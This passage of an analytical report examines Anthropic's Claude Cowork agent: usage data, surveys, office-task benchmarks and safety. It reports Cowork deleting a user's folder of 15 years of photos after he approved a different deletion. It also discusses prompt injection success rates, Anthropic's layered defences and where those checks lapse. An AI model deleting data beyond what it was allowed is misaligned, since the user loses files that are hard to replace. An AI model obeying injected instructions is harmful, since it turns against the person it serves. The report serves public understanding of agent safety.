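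Cherny also told Lenny's Newsletter that Cowork was "immediately a hit", whereas Claude Code took months to catch on. He gave no user numbers. The host, Lenny Rachitsky, thought millions of people had used Cowork soon after its launch, and Cherny neither confirmed nor corrected this. Cowork also had an easier start than Claude Code because it had a better model, didn't require a terminal and followed a product that was already famous.

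### Anthropic's study of 1.2 million sessions

Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026), published on 7 July, provides the most detailed evidence on what people do with Cowork. Anthropic sampled 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organisations between 11 and 31 May. An automated system sorted the sessions into 20 categories of work. Anthropic's analysts saw only the totals, not the sessions themselves.

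| Category | Share of sampled sessions |
|---|---|
| Business process and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| DevOps and infrastructure (running software and servers) | 7% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis and business intelligence | 5.8% |
| Document processing and extraction | 4.1% |
| Sales and revenue operations | 4% |
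| Personal assistance | 3.8% |
| Education | 2.4% |
| Meeting intelligence | 1.8% |
| Legal and compliance | 1.3% |
| Customer support | 0.8% |
| Seven other categories together | About 4% |

About 84% of the sessions fell outside the two software categories. This sample matters because it comes from many organisations outside Anthropic, whereas the early reports of office work with Claude Code came mostly from Anthropic's own staff. Cowork is meant for work other than coding, so some of the 84% is unsurprising. The share of sessions about software, nearly one in six, is perhaps more surprising.

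The figures don't show how many users were non-engineers, because the system classified tasks, not people. If a programmer asks for a slide deck, the session counts as content creation. Anthropic suggests that developers use Cowork for communication related to their coding.

It is also hard to tell how much particular professions use Cowork. There is no category for finance, marketing or human resources. Anthropic puts most of that work under business operations, which probably partly explains why that category is so large. There is no figure for accounting. Legal and compliance work made up 1.3% of sessions, but lawyers could still be heavy users, since they are a small part of the workforce.

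Anthropic sampled at most a fixed number of sessions per hour, so the data cannot show whether total use grew. The cap also gives quiet hours too much weight. If office tasks cluster in the working day, their true share may be slightly higher than the table shows. The shares shifted around 11 May in a way that suggested a change in Anthropic's labelling and not in its users, so the company counted only sessions after the shift. Anthropic gives no error rate for the automated sorting.

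Anthropic also did not measure quality or time saved, so a session counts the same whether the user sent the finished report to a client or threw it away.

### "The work around the work"

Anthropic's main conclusion is that roughly half of Cowork's use is "the work around the work", meaning tasks that are part of many jobs but rarely anyone's core responsibility. It gets this figure by adding the two largest categories. In its example, a lawyer might leave formatting and filing to Cowork and spend the time saved on difficult cases. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code, which developers mostly use for the central parts of their job.

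This fits what Cherny was hearing in January. He told Nolan that people used Cowork for tedious work such as moving data between spreadsheets and organising email. He used it himself to message colleagues who hadn't updated a shared spreadsheet. He had also heard of a researcher who used it to search museum archives for basketry collections, which sounds closer to the core of a researcher's job.

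But Anthropic's categories can't show whether a task is part of a user's core work. Reconciling spreadsheets is a chore for a sales manager but core work for a bookkeeper, and copywriting is core work for a copywriter. Anthropic would need users' job titles to tell these cases apart. The lawyer in its example is hypothetical.

If Anthropic's reading is right, it supports the February forecast better than the January one. Cowork is useful in many kinds of job, as Cherny expected. But in software, the agent took over writing code, which is programmers' main output. The use of Cowork for status reports and slide decks doesn't show that AI is taking over the main work of accountants or lawyers. The study also measures how much of Cowork's use is office work, rather than how much office work AI does, which is what the January forecast is about.

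### Surveys and tests from outside Anthropic

Surveys give a rough idea of that second quantity. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's page of results from its polls of US employees, 16% used AI at work daily in August 2026 and 53% used it at least a few times a year. Daily use was 13% in February, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

Gallup's figures cover every kind of AI, including chatbots, so the share of employees using an agent like Cowork every day must be lower. They also cover people who rarely sit at a computer, so finance and professional services are a fairer comparison. Even in those industries, only 29% and 24% of employees, respectively, used AI every day. In August, AI was still far from producing nearly all office work.

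Giving employees access to AI doesn't ensure that they use it. DoorDash recently gave all 4,000 of its employees access to Cowork, according to Anthropic, which doesn't say how many use it. In Gallup's August data, 49% of employees said their organisation had introduced AI, but only 32% used it at least a few times a week.

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) between 4 May and 8 June, a period that includes all three weeks of Anthropic's sample. Eighty per cent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year before.

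Side tasks could explain part of this gap, because a manager can finish a status report sooner without the company earning any more. The cost of AI could also contribute, and about a fifth of respondents said operating costs had limited their use of it. So could the sample, since over 70% of the people who rated their own productivity were executives or senior managers, who may not be typical. The survey covered all AI and ended less than five months after Cowork's launch, so it is weak evidence about Cowork.

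The same survey gives Cherny's February forecast some support. Among respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller companies stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* highlights the figures by function, with 12% scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. Agents were therefore about as common in managing a company's information as in writing its software, though not very common in either.

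Gallup's findings also fit the idea that AI helps mainly with individual tasks. In May, 65% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI said it had improved productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

These surveys rely on people's own impressions and don't check the work itself, but researchers have designed tests that do. *ShellBench* (2026) lists seven collections of professional tasks for agents. In one of them, GDPval, experts compare a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations without knowing which is which. Another, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. Tests like these cover the core work of a profession, which Anthropic's session counts can't separate from other work.

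Checking office work takes a lot of effort. *OfficeTown* (2026) has 406 tasks and 4,836 grading criteria, or about 12 per task. In one task, the agent compares two ways of clamping a workpiece, and the criteria include whether its spreadsheet agrees with its calculation code. A manager who gets a report from Cowork usually has no such list. Even a high score on prepared files wouldn't show how well an agent handles a real company's messy folders.

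### The case for early release

Of the seven collections *ShellBench* lists, only AutomationBench includes a safety test. Cherny argues that some evidence about safety can come only from real use. He told Lenny's Newsletter that researchers study a model at three levels. They first look inside it, for example to see whether neurons related to deception are active. They then test its behaviour in artificial situations. Finally, they watch what it does with real users, because a model can do well at the first two levels and worse at the third.

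Anthropic used Claude Code internally for four or five months before releasing it because it wasn't sure the agent was safe. Cherny said Cowork had looked good inside the company and with a few customers, and that Anthropic released it early, as a research preview, to find out whether it was safe in the real world.

Cherny is right that no laboratory can anticipate every folder and vague instruction. But Cowork can't have had a comparable internal trial in its finished form, since the team built it in ten days. Cherny's answer was that technical users had already tested its foundation, Claude Code. Those users could show how the agent behaved, but not how an office worker would respond when it went wrong. Early release also means that some problems are discovered only after they affect customers.

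### Deleted files

At launch, Anthropic warned that Cowork might misunderstand an instruction and delete files. Less than two weeks later, Nolan reported that the company had added deletion protection after a user accidentally lost files. Cherny called the feature "quite innovative". Anthropic now says Cowork needs the user's explicit permission before it permanently deletes anything.

A case from 7 February shows that asking permission to delete some files does not always protect the others. The investor Nick Davidov asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. Cowork asked whether it could delete temporary Office files, and he agreed, according to his X post quoted by dev.ua. It then deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photos.

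Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* describes a screenshot in which Claude explains that its script ran a delete command on a folder Claude took to be separate and empty. The photos weren't in the computer's trash, but Apple's support staff told Davidov how to restore them from iCloud. The AI Incident Database lists the case as an allegation because the account is Davidov's own.

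Davidov had approved a deletion, but Claude carried out a different one. The permission request could not protect the photos because Claude had not correctly identified what it was about to delete. Landymore calls Davidov a developer, so technical knowledge was little help either. Davidov later advised keeping Cowork away from "anything that is hard to repair". His case and that of the unnamed user in January can't show how often this happens without a count of users and losses.

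Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a help page the company has updated since October, recommends a separate working folder and backups of important files. According to the page, the deletion protection doesn't apply when Claude clicks and types directly on the user's screen, and Claude can then delete files outside the folders the user has connected.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is a deliberate attack, unlike the mistake that lost Davidov his files. When Cowork launched, The Decoder cited Anthropic data showing that these attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, more than 30% of the time when attackers had ten attempts. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reported the same month that researchers had found a weakness in Cowork.

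Willison objected that Anthropic could not fairly ask non-programmers to watch for signs of an attack. The Decoder similarly argued that IT administrators should decide what Cowork may access, not users who have never heard of prompt injection.

Anthropic has since made the attacks much harder. On 25 July, Willison (2026) quoted a post in which Cherny called the new Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Cherny described three defences in a talk at Y Combinator's Startup School the day after the model's release (Huxiu published the talk in Chinese in August). Anthropic trains the model to ignore hidden instructions, a detector looks for the neuron activity that occurs during an injection, and another check screens the agent's actions. With all three in place, he said, Anthropic could no longer demonstrate a successful attack.

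Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark, a single prompt injection attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For the earlier Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. The January result may come from a different test, but the improvement looks large.

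Even a low success rate matters when there are many targets. If the 0.2% benchmark rate held and no other defence stopped the attack, an attacker who tried once on each of 10,000 users would succeed about 20 times. Cherny wrote, in a post quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, that the layers together bring the success rate to about zero, but he was describing Claude Code. Cowork has a similar check on actions, but it skips most connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow", and users can turn off approvals altogether. On its help page, Anthropic calls the chance of an attack "still non-zero".

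The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks it is impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, though he agrees that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. In June, after about 6,000 attempts to attack one agent had failed, Willison (2026) similarly thought the AI companies' training was working, but he still advised against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

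The help page still contains the advice Willison objected to in January. It now also lists signs that a non-programmer could notice, such as Claude opening files or websites the user never mentioned. The list addresses part of his objection, but only for users who watch Claude work. Cowork can now run scheduled tasks while the user's computer is off, and few people would sit through the 20-hour runs Cherny expects.

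Anthropic recommends against using scheduled tasks to make purchases, handle sensitive files or send messages on the user's behalf. It also advises against giving Cowork in general access to sensitive files "like financial documents", which would rule out most of an accountant's work.
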